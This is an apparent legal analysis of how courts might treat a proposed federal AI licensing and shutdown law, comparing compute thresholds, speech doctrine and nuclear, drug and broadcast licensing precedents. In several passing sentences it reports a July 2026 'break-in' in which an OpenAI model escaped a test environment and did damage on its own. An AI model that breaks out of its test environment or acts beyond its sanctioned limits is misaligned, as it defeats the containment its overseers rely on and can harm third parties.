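The Court took up agency fines again on June 4, 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*. The FCC had found that AT&T and Verizon failed to protect their customers' location data and issued orders for more than $100 million in penalties, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). The companies said *Jarkesy* entitled them to a jury first. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for eight justices, disagreed because the orders did not finally settle what the companies owed. Mayer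 Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explained that an agency may find a violation and calculate a penalty without a jury if the company has to pay only after a jury considers the case afresh. Justice Thomas dissented. He thought the ruling punished the companies for paying an order they had believed was binding.

Congress could copy the FCC's penalty system in an AI law. The Secretary would announce a penalty, and the Justice Department would have to sue to collect it and prove the violation to a jury. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026) observed that the Court relied partly on an explicit right to a jury in the FCC's statute, so an AI law should include one too. If the law instead let the Secretary collect $10 million a day after only a department hearing, the government would need a court to follow *Atlas Roofing*.

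A jury trial years later would not fully protect a developer if daily penalties kept accumulating in the meantime. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that Minnesota could not set penalties for breaking its railroad rate laws so high that no company would dare to challenge the laws in court. A developer could make the same argument against the AI Kill Switch Act's penalties of $20 million a day, unless a judge could suspend them. The Seventh Amendment right to a jury would not help a developer that had lost a license or received a shutdown order, because neither involves a claim for money.

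### A right to develop AI

A developer might also argue that due process protects the freedom to build AI, even if the procedure for restricting it is fair. The Supreme Court took a similar view of business in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when it struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because the limit interfered with freedom of contract. The Court abandoned that approach in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), which upheld a minimum wage for women.

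Under this part of due process, the Court today gives extra protection mainly to rights "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", the test in *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997). Training a model with 10^26 operations has no such history. The developer could describe the right more broadly, as a freedom to invent or use one's own computers. But *Glucksberg* calls for a careful description of the right, and Congress has long regulated dangerous inventions. Montana passed a "right to compute" law in 2025 that requires strong reasons for state restrictions on computing, but a state law can't limit Congress.

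A court would therefore apply rational-basis review, and preventing mass deaths is plainly a legitimate reason for a license. The developer could still try to show that the law only protected established companies. Louisiana let only funeral directors sell caskets, and in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013) the Fifth Circuit ruled for monks who made them because the state could not connect that rule to safety or consumer protection. An AI license would fail on this ground only if it were almost as hard to justify.

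## Compute thresholds and case-by-case judgment

The license and the two reports apply to any model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Only the shutdown order also requires a finding of danger. A categorical rule like this is easy to apply, but it will cover some safe models and miss some dangerous ones. Congress could instead write a fact-sensitive rule that restricts only models officials have tested and found dangerous. The Senate negotiators seem to prefer that approach, and according to Stan they would add a duty of care, generally a duty to take reasonable precautions.

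A court would almost certainly accept a compute threshold for deciding who must report. The threshold alone is a weak reason for keeping a chatbot from the public, so a release licensing rule would be more likely to survive review if crossing the threshold triggered only a test of the model.

### Counting to 10^26

Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a model as 6 times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses this formula for training and counts only the first two operations per parameter when a model is producing answers.

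A model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10^26 and the mandates apply. The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a developer could avoid the mandates by stopping at 16 trillion and would probably lose very little capability.

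The count also depends on any further training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers to practice problems, and the developer adjusts it to favor the answers that score well. Suppose the model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens generates 6 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them. The extra training adds 6 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25, still below the threshold. Generating the answers adds another 1.2 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26, above the threshold.

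H.R. 9925 counts computing for reinforcement learning, which probably includes both steps, but the model mandates don't settle the question. For a much smaller model, *Thomson* (2026) followed European Union guidelines and counted even the 32 chips that ran another model to grade the answers.

Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token, so training it on roughly 15 trillion tokens took only about 3 × 10^24 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such designs raise questions about which computing a law should count.

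### Models on the wrong side of the line

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training compute thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold aren't dangerous. Neither is guaranteed, because developers may learn to spread a training run across many small clusters, and there are already several ways to build a capable model below the threshold.

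Distillation means training a small model on a larger model's answers. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of those answers takes 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the threshold, even if the small model inherits much of the larger one's skill at hacking. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as separating what a model can do from its original training run.

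A model can also do better with more computing power while answering, because it can reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might then take only 10^24. A law could count this computing too, but a developer can't know during training how much its customers will use.

Even the leading companies have not always used more training compute for newer models. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

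The threshold covers too much as well as too little. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI had trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time of its release, but that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The model mandates would also cover a very large weather model, while H.R. 9925 would not, because it is limited to models designed for general use. But the bill adds the compute from the original training run to that of any later retraining, so someone who downloaded a covered model and retrained it for an afternoon might count as the developer of a new covered model.

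Lowering a compute threshold would cover more dangerous uses of AI, but also more harmless ones. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that existing compute limits still allow several kinds of harmful campaign, but that limits low enough to stop them would disrupt ordinary work such as spam filtering and protein research. Experts also disagree on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals for international agreements that would ban training above a fixed number of operations, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27.

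A law could use test results instead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes testing whether a model can complete a long simulated cyberattack from start to finish. No model did so before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6. A yes-or-no result is harder to dispute than a cutoff score. But the paper warns that the test must specify how much computing power the model may use, since a model that fails with a little may pass with more.

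A license to train a model can't be based on test results, though, because there is no finished model to test. Congress would have to base the licensing rule on the expected size of the training run or some other prediction.

### How closely the line must fit

Under rational-basis review, a poor fit hardly matters. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Congress required cable television systems to get a local franchise but exempted those that served only commonly owned buildings and didn't cross public land. Companies that wired separately owned buildings to a shared rooftop dish said the distinction made no sense. The FCC itself told the court of appeals that it knew of no policy reason for the distinction beyond those one of the judges had suggested, and the court of appeals struck the distinction down.

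The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Thomas wrote that Congress may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and that a court may uphold a law for a reason Congress never considered. He suggested two such reasons: commonly owned systems might be too small to be worth regulating, and their tenants might bargain better through a single landlord. Because Congress has to draw the line somewhere, he wrote, the line's exact position is "virtually unreviewable".

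A developer with a harmless model at 1.2 × 10^26 operations would therefore lose if its only complaint was that the rule exempted a rival's dangerous model at 9 × 10^25. Congress could have thought that larger models are usually more capable, or that the government has enough staff to supervise only a few companies. Mark and Scher also think a dispute over a release restriction is unlikely to raise an equal protection issue.

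Courts require a closer fit when a rule restricts speech. Massachusetts barred most people from standing within 35 feet of the entrances to abortion clinics because crowds had blocked patients. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and struck down the law. Most of the evidence concerned one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, but the law covered every clinic in the state at all times and kept away people who only wanted to talk quietly with patients. The state could have prosecuted people who blocked the doors or sought court orders against them. The state argued that a fixed zone was easier to enforce, but the Court didn't consider that a sufficient reason.

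The developer of a harmless chatbot would compare itself to the quiet counselors in *McCullen*. The government would answer that a police officer can see who is blocking a door, but nobody can tell which large models are dangerous without testing them. That is a good reason to delay the release of every covered model for a short test, but not for longer.

Leaving out dangerous models is usually a less serious defect. In *TikTok v. Garland*, TikTok argued that other apps collected just as much data, and the Court replied that the government doesn't have to solve a whole problem at once. But under strict scrutiny, a large gap can suggest that the government doesn't believe its own reasons. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, California had restricted violent video games because it said they harmed children, but it left violent cartoons alone, and the Court called the law "wildly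 underinclusive". A licensing rule would have a similar weakness if it blocked a large model for explaining nerve agents but allowed a distilled copy that gave the same explanation.

### Predictions of harm

The government would defend the threshold with a prediction, since no AI model has yet caused the mass deaths that the mandates are meant to prevent. Judges often defer to Congress's predictions, but how much depends on the level of scrutiny and the subject.

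In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, predicting that many stations would otherwise lose their audience and fail. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back because the government hadn't shown that the danger was real. After the parties spent 18 months gathering evidence, the Court upheld the law 5–4 in 1997. It considered only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and did not decide for itself whether the stations would have failed. It also found the burden modest, since about 95 percent of cable systems had not dropped any programming to comply.

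A developer would point out that Congress in *Turner* had studied an industry with decades of history, in which cable companies had already dropped stations. The government has less history to draw on for AI, but it has test results and the July 2026 break-in by an OpenAI model. That evidence would support a prediction about hacking much better than one about biological weapons.

Under strict scrutiny, a prediction alone is usually not enough to justify a law. In *Brown*, California cited *Turner* to argue that legislators could choose between conflicting studies of video games. The Court replied that *Turner* had applied only intermediate scrutiny and that California needed direct proof that the games caused harm.

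*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is the government's best answer to *Brown*. The plaintiffs wanted to teach peaceful dispute settlement under international law to a Kurdish group that the State Department had designated as a terrorist organization. The Court accepted the government's prediction that even this help could free the group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. It didn't demand "hard proof", because information about national security threats is scarce and the threats change. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have allowed punishment only if the speaker knew or intended that the help would further terrorism.

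The ban in *Humanitarian Law Project* was therefore categorical, and it survived demanding judicial review. But officials had first made an individual finding about each group it covered. A compute threshold requires no such finding about a model, so the case would better support an order against a model that had failed a test than a rule holding back every large model.

Courts also give agencies some deference, but agencies must explain their decisions. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court let the FCC relax a limit on owning television stations even though its data were imperfect, because it had asked for better data and received none, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. The FCC lost in the Sixth Circuit's *Cincinnati Bell v. FCC* (1995) because it gave no support for its common-sense prediction about how companies would behave. To move the threshold, the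 Secretary would probably need only a short record of test results, but would have to explain the new number.

### Flat rules and balancing tests in court

Judges face a similar choice when they decide how to apply the Constitution. They can announce a flat rule, such as requiring the government to pay almost always when it physically takes property. Or they can weigh several factors in each case, as they do under *Mathews* to decide how much of a hearing someone is due.

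Flat rules are predictable and leave less room for a judge's own preferences. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the government asked the Supreme Court to weigh the value of a kind of speech against its harm to society when deciding whether the First Amendment covers it. The Court called the idea "startling and dangerous" and struck down a ban on videos of animal cruelty. But a flat rule may come from an unusual case. If the first case about model weights involved a company selling a coding assistant, a ruling that weights are never speech would also apply to a university that published them for study.

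The Third Circuit's test for code would avoid that problem, but a developer would have trouble predicting the result before releasing a model. Courts still know little about AI, so the first ones to rule will probably limit their decisions to the facts of each case. The Supreme Court has given them another reason to do so.

### Facial challenges after Moody

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), trade groups brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws on social media. The lower courts had considered mainly Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Supreme Court vacated both decisions because the laws might also apply to direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or payments on Venmo.

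A court hearing a facial challenge under the First Amendment must first determine everything the law covers, then decide which applications are unconstitutional. The challenger wins only if those applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. This standard is easier to meet than the ordinary *Salerno* test, but Justice Kagan wrote that the Court had still "made facial challenges hard to win". Justice Barrett, concurring, thought that judging so many platforms and functions at once might be impossible.

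A developer that challenged the release license on its face would have to address how it applies to chatbots, downloadable weights, coding agents, and models that design proteins or drive trucks. The license may well be unconstitutional for a chatbot that only answers questions, but it is probably valid for weights that people merely run. The threshold's breadth would thus help the government in a facial challenge but hurt it when a court asked how well the rule fits its purpose. *Moody* doesn't explain whether to count models, companies or users, and if most use is of chatbots, a judge might count them most heavily.

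The reporting mandates are easier to challenge on their face because every developer has to answer the same questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided weeks after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit still found California's required assessments of children's services probably invalid on their face because the requirement raised the same problem for every business. A developer could also rely on *Lakewood*, the newsrack case, to argue that a licensing rule that gives an official unlimited discretion is defective in every application. Otherwise, the developer would do better to bring an as-applied challenge with detailed evidence about one model.

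### A threshold that triggers an assessment

Congress could combine the two kinds of rule by using the threshold only to choose which models officials examine and letting them restrict only models that fail. Ansari similarly considers training compute useful for a first screening but insufficient by itself. A release license with a 30-day deadline, a written finding and a court hearing would work this way.

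This design would help the government at every level of scrutiny. If the compute threshold only triggered a factual report, it would need only a rational basis. A short test would burden the developer of a harmless model much less than an open-ended ban, which would help the government under the intermediate scrutiny applied in *McCullen*. If officials then tried to stop a release, they would be defending a finding about that particular model, which strict scrutiny would probably require.

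Combining a numerical threshold with case-by-case decisions has some precedent. The FCC once required cable systems with more than 3,500 subscribers to produce their own programs, but let them seek waivers for financial hardship. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *United States v. Midwest Video* (1972), though without a majority opinion or a decision on a First Amendment claim.

H.R. 9925 already combines a compute threshold with case-by-case judgment. The threshold triggers the reporting duties, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. A final emergency order would require a written finding about the model.

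Individual assessment gives officials more room to favor some developers over others. A company that has criticized the president can more easily prove how many operations it used than that its model is safe. The June export-control letter singled out Anthropic, which a purely numerical rule would not have allowed. Published tests and a prompt hearing would reduce the risk of favoritism.

A hybrid would still miss dangerous models below the threshold. H.R. 9925 lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, so officials could exempt harmless models but could not add a dangerous distilled one. Congress could add a second trigger for models distilled from a covered model, or for any model known to have completed a specified attack in testing. The testing trigger would cover small developers who may never have run the test, so it should apply only after officials have notified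 them.

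## What courts decided about nuclear power, drugs and broadcasting

Federal agencies already decide who may run a nuclear reactor, sell a new drug or operate a radio station. Courts have upheld all three licensing systems, so supporters of AI licensing often use them as models. Mark and Scher, for example, propose that developers deal with regulators at every stage, as drug companies do. They also propose adapting the nuclear rule that reactors must have features to prevent accidents. For AI, such features might include keeping a model disconnected from outside networks.

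The comparison helps the government most in defending the training license and the shutdown order, and much less in defending a license to release a chatbot. The nuclear and drug cases upheld licenses for products that don't produce speech, and the broadcasting cases depended on a shortage of radio frequencies that has no real counterpart in AI.

### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors for the first time, but only with a license. It requires the licensing agency to protect "the common defense and security" and "the health and safety of the public", and leaves most of the details to the agency. That agency was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over its licensing work.

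In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a company build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit, although the Commission's own safety advisers would not vouch for the design. Three labor unions objected that the Commission had to find the reactor safe to operate before anyone built it. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), seven Supreme Court justices ruled for the Commission because Congress had set up licensing in stages. To allow construction, the Commission needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run safely at the site. It could make the definitive safety finding when the company applied to operate the reactor. Justice Brennan added that the company was building at its own risk, and that the Commission could not treat the money already spent as a reason to grant the operating license.

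Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, doubted that officials would ignore the money a company had already spent. Once a company has spent millions, he wrote, the momentum is on its side, and no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The company got its operating license, and in 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

Lawyers cite the D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) for the breadth of the agency's power. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself, wanted the Commission to consider whether Cuba might bomb two reactors planned for a site 25 miles south of the city. The Commission refused to consider enemy attacks at all. The court upheld that choice and described the Act as "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave the agency. The court thought an applicant had to guard against its own "treachery,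 negligence, or incapacity" but not against foreign enemies.

An AI law should specify whether developers must guard against harm caused by outsiders, such as a spy who steals a model's weights or a customer who misuses the model. Much of what officials fear from AI involves such people, and the phrase "risk of catastrophic harm" leaves unclear whether the developer must guard against them.

Neither case seriously tested whether the Act was constitutional. The unions argued only about what the statute meant. Siegel did claim that the Commission had denied him due process by limiting his cross-examination, but the court rejected that claim in one sentence and did not rule on nondelegation. A challenger could even cite the words "virtually unique" to argue that the Act is an exception, not a model for other industries.

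The nuclear cases show how far judges will trust an agency that faces scientific uncertainty. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license reactors on the assumption that permanently stored waste would not significantly harm the environment. The Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

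An agency may also pause licensing. In 1977, after President Carter asked for a delay, the Commission suspended its work on licenses for recycling plutonium from used fuel. The concern was that someone might divert the plutonium to make weapons. Companies with plants planned or nearly finished in South Carolina sued. The Third Circuit upheld the pause in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979) because it would last only about two years, while the government studied safer methods. But the court warned that the Commission could not avoid deciding on applications by declaring an open-ended moratorium. A developer could quote that warning if the Secretary used the lack of a deadline for model licenses to put off a decision.

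The most recent case decided who may challenge the Commission's licenses in court. The Commission had licensed a private company to store used reactor fuel in West Texas. Texas and Fasken, a local oil and ranching business, persuaded the Fifth Circuit to cancel the license. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, 6–3, without deciding whether the license was lawful. By statute, only a "party" to the licensing proceeding, meaning the applicant or someone the Commission has allowed to intervene, may challenge the result. Texas had sent in comments but never asked to intervene, and the Commission had denied Fasken's request to do so. Justice Gorsuch dissented, calling the license "unlawful" and both challengers "aggrieved", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case* (2025).

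This ruling would not keep a developer out of court if the Secretary refused it a license, because the developer would be an applicant. A state or safety group that thought the Secretary had licensed a dangerous model might find it harder to sue. The model license doesn't create a proceeding that outsiders could join, so the Administrative Procedure Act would probably apply. That act lets any "person" harmed by an agency's action sue. If Congress copied the nuclear statute instead, an outsider would first have to persuade the agency to let it join the proceeding.

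### Drugs

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company first tests the drug on a few dozen people, then several hundred, then as many as several thousand. Since 1962 it has had to prove that the drug is effective as well as safe.

The Abigail Alliance, a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters, argued that people with no other treatment left have a constitutional right to buy drugs that have passed only the first round of tests. The group said testing took nearly seven years on average, which amounted to a death sentence for these patients. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed that the right exists, but the full court disagreed, 8–2, in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). Future justice Brett Kavanaugh was in the majority.

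The patients relied on history, pointing out that doctors and patients had judged for themselves whether a drug worked until Congress stepped in. Judge Griffith answered that governments had controlled unsafe drugs since a Virginia law of 1736, and that the drugs the patients wanted had not been proven safe either. Regulation of effectiveness came later, he explained, because officials could not judge it reliably until scientists developed the modern clinical trial. In any case, he wrote, the past absence of regulation doesn't create a right to be free of it; otherwise drivers could claim a right to ignore speed limits. Judge Rogers, dissenting, described the right more broadly, as a right to try to save one's own life.

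The court found no fundamental right, so it applied rational-basis review and upheld the FDA's policy, according to SCOTUSblog. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2018, Congress chose to give some of these patients a way to get experimental drugs, though the Constitution did not require it.

Courts have been much less willing to uphold drug regulations that restrict what companies say. Drug makers bought pharmacy records showing what each doctor prescribed so their sales staff could tailor their pitches. Vermont barred companies from using the records for marketing without the doctor's consent but let others, such as researchers, have them. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law, 6–3, because it singled out one kind of message and one kind of speaker.

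The Second Circuit soon applied the same reasoning to federal drug law. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative the FDA had approved for narcolepsy. A doctor working with investigators recorded him saying it could also help with chronic pain and other conditions. A jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a "misbranded" drug, meaning one whose label lacked adequate directions for the use he was promoting.

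In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit threw out Caronia's conviction by a vote of two to one. Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for other conditions (off-label use), and professors may recommend it. The majority saw little point in silencing only the manufacturer, and held that punishing truthful promotion of off-label use would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Judge Livingston dissented because she thought Caronia's words were simply evidence of how he intended people to use the drug. She feared the ruling would weaken the whole system of drug approval.

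The ruling was narrower than she feared, since the Second Circuit limited it to approved drugs with lawful off-label uses. The FDA can still keep an unapproved drug off the market. But the case could limit the conditions the Secretary could attach to an AI license. Suppose the Secretary licensed a model for writing software, and customers could lawfully use it for chemistry too. Under *Caronia*, the Secretary probably could not punish the developer for truthfully telling customers that the model is good at chemistry. Congress could avoid the problem by banning the dangerous use, because the First Amendment doesn't protect advertising for something illegal.

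### Broadcasting and scarce frequencies

Broadcasting is the only one of the three systems in which the government licenses speakers. A 1912 law required radio operators to have a license, but a court ruled in 1926 that the Secretary of Commerce could not control which frequencies they used. Almost 200 new stations went on the air within months, many of them interfering with each other's signals. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927 and then the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the FCC grant a license if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

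In 1941 the FCC announced that it would refuse licenses to stations that gave national networks too much control over their programs. NBC argued that the public-interest standard was too vague and that the rules violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected both claims in *NBC v. United States* (1943). Justice Frankfurter wrote that "unlike other modes of expression, radio inherently is not available to all," so the government may choose among applicants. He added that the case would be different if the FCC chose among them based on their political, economic or social views.

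The Court took the scarcity argument further in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania station had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook free time to reply, under its policy requiring broadcasters to cover public issues fairly. The justices upheld the order unanimously. They reasoned that the government can require a broadcaster to share its frequency because the government must deny that frequency to others. They also considered the rights of viewers and listeners more important than the broadcaster's.

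Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. Supporters argued that starting a rival paper had become so expensive that a few owners controlled public debate. The Court did not think high costs justified telling editors what to print. In *Turner*, it also refused to apply *Red Lion* to cable television, because cable channels don't interfere with one another.

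In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court reviewed a federal law against sending indecent material to minors online. The government asked for the lenient review that broadcasting rules get. The Court attributed that leniency to broadcasting's long history of regulation, the scarcity of frequencies when broadcasting began, and programs that come into the home uninvited. It found none of these conditions online, where almost anyone could publish, and struck down the main parts of the law. The case for lenient review has weakened even for radio and television. The FCC dropped the fairness policy in 1987, partly because there were so many more stations, and Justice Thomas wrote in 2009 that *Red Lion* and *NBC* should be reconsidered.

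### Five points of comparison

The table compares the three industries with advanced AI on the points that mattered most in these cases.

| | Nuclear power | Drugs | Broadcasting | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical hazard | Severe | Direct harm to patients | Almost none | Shown for hacking, less certain for biological weapons |
| Expressive content | None in the reactor | None in the drug, much in its promotion | Nearly everything | Most of what a chatbot produces, little of what a protein-design model does |
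| Scarcity | Played no part | Played no part | Limited frequencies | Costly chips and electricity |
| Prior regulation | From the start of the private industry | Centuries of safety rules | Since before regular broadcasts | No general federal license |
| Ability to measure risk | Limited at first | Good, but slow | Easy for interference | Uneven |

The government's best argument is that advanced AI is dangerous. Preventing a disaster is a compelling interest whether the cause is a reactor or a computer program, and the break-in by an OpenAI model in July 2026 showed that a model can do damage on its own. But a reactor or a drug harms people directly, while a chatbot's instructions for making a poison harm no one until somebody follows them. A judge would ask why the government couldn't prosecute that person instead.

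The nuclear and drug cases are hard to apply to AI mainly because AI has expressive content. Nobody in *Power Reactor* or *Abigail Alliance* claimed that a reactor or a drug was speech. Two appeals courts asked whether encryption software was expressive even though the government treated it as a munition, so calling a model hazardous would not settle whether it is speech. The best-known nuclear case about speech, *Progressive*, concerned a magazine article, not a reactor.

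Government lawyers might argue that AI has its own kind of scarcity, because only a few companies can afford enough chips and electricity to train the largest models. That argument from economic scarcity failed in *Tornillo*. A chip shortage raises prices, but one company's training run doesn't interfere with another's the way two stations on the same frequency do. Scarcity also doesn't explain why a license should depend on safety, since the natural remedy for a shortage would be to share out the chips.

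The lack of earlier AI regulation helps developers less than they might hope. *Abigail Alliance* is a good precedent against anyone who claims a right to build AI because nobody needed permission before. A history of regulation matters more in speech cases, since *Reno* treated broadcasting's long regulation as one reason for lenient review. It also affects whether officials may inspect a laboratory without a warrant. A licensing law passed now would not give the government that history for many years.

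The nuclear cases help the government on measuring risk, because courts did not insist on mature science. In *Power Reactor*, the Court let construction go ahead before the Commission could say that the reactor would be safe, and Brennan expected some of the problems to be solved during the work. AI officials could likewise start with imperfect tests and improve them. But those cases were about statutes, and judges only had to decide whether the agency had acted reasonably. If a license restricts speech, the government has to show that it needs the restriction, and a test that can't separate dangerous models from safe ones would be poor evidence of that need.

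Speed is a related problem. A company may sell the same drug for decades, so a trial lasting years can be worthwhile, but newer models often replace an AI model within months. Mark and Scher themselves warn that agency procedures may be too slow for AI. A faster review would have to rely on less evidence than the FDA gets.

### Which cases each side would cite

The government would defend the training license mainly with *Power Reactor*. An unfinished model can't be tested, just as no one could test the unbuilt Lake Erie reactor, so the Secretary could allow training on limited evidence and decide about release later. The developer would train at its own risk and could not claim that permission to train entitled it to release the model. The government would also cite *Siegel* and *Westinghouse* to support broad authority for the Secretary and a short pause in licensing.

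The developer would answer that those cases interpreted a statute and did not involve speech. It could also point out that a reactor can't release radiation before it has fuel, whereas a model can be dangerous as soon as it is trained, as the OpenAI break-in from a test environment showed. That difference weakens the comparison between training and construction, but it hardly helps the developer, because it gives the government a reason to demand more evidence before training starts.

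For the release license, the government would cite the drug approval system and *NBC*. The drug comparison is fairly strong for a model that designs proteins and never talks to the public. For a chatbot, the developer would cite *Reno* and *Tornillo* against the broadcasting cases, and *Sorrell* if officials treated some messages or speakers worse than others. It could also quote *NBC* if the Secretary seemed to be refusing a model because of its political views. In an earlier case, *Trinity Methodist Church v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932), the federal appeals court in Washington let officials take a preacher's station off the air for his attacks on public figures and religious groups, and denied that this was a prior restraint. Courts would probably not follow that decision today, but it shows how a licensing office can use a vague standard to silence a speaker.

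A user might also sue, such as a patient who wanted medical advice from a model that the Secretary had refused to license. *Abigail Alliance* would defeat a claim that due process guarantees access to the model, but it would not settle whether the First Amendment protects the patient's right to read the advice. On the First Amendment claim, the patient could cite *Caronia*, where the judges objected to keeping truthful information from doctors and patients for their own good.

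Drug law offers the closest match to the shutdown order. The Secretary of Health and Human Services may suspend a drug's approval at once if it poses an "imminent hazard to the public health". Secretary Joseph Califano used this power in 1977 to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to a frequently fatal buildup of acid in the blood. Doctors who wanted to keep prescribing it sued, and in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) a federal judge in Washington refused to block the suspension. The challenger would reply that the drug statute entitles the company to an expedited hearing, while the shutdown order does not.

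Opponents of a model might also ask a court to make the Secretary shut it down, but they would probably lose. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's refusal to close or slow down 20 nuclear plants whose emergency cooling systems critics considered inadequate. The court quoted the agency's statement that the law did not require an "unattainable guarantee of risk-free operation". A developer fighting a shutdown order could use the same words to argue that an imminent risk of catastrophe must mean more than a risk that nobody can rule out.
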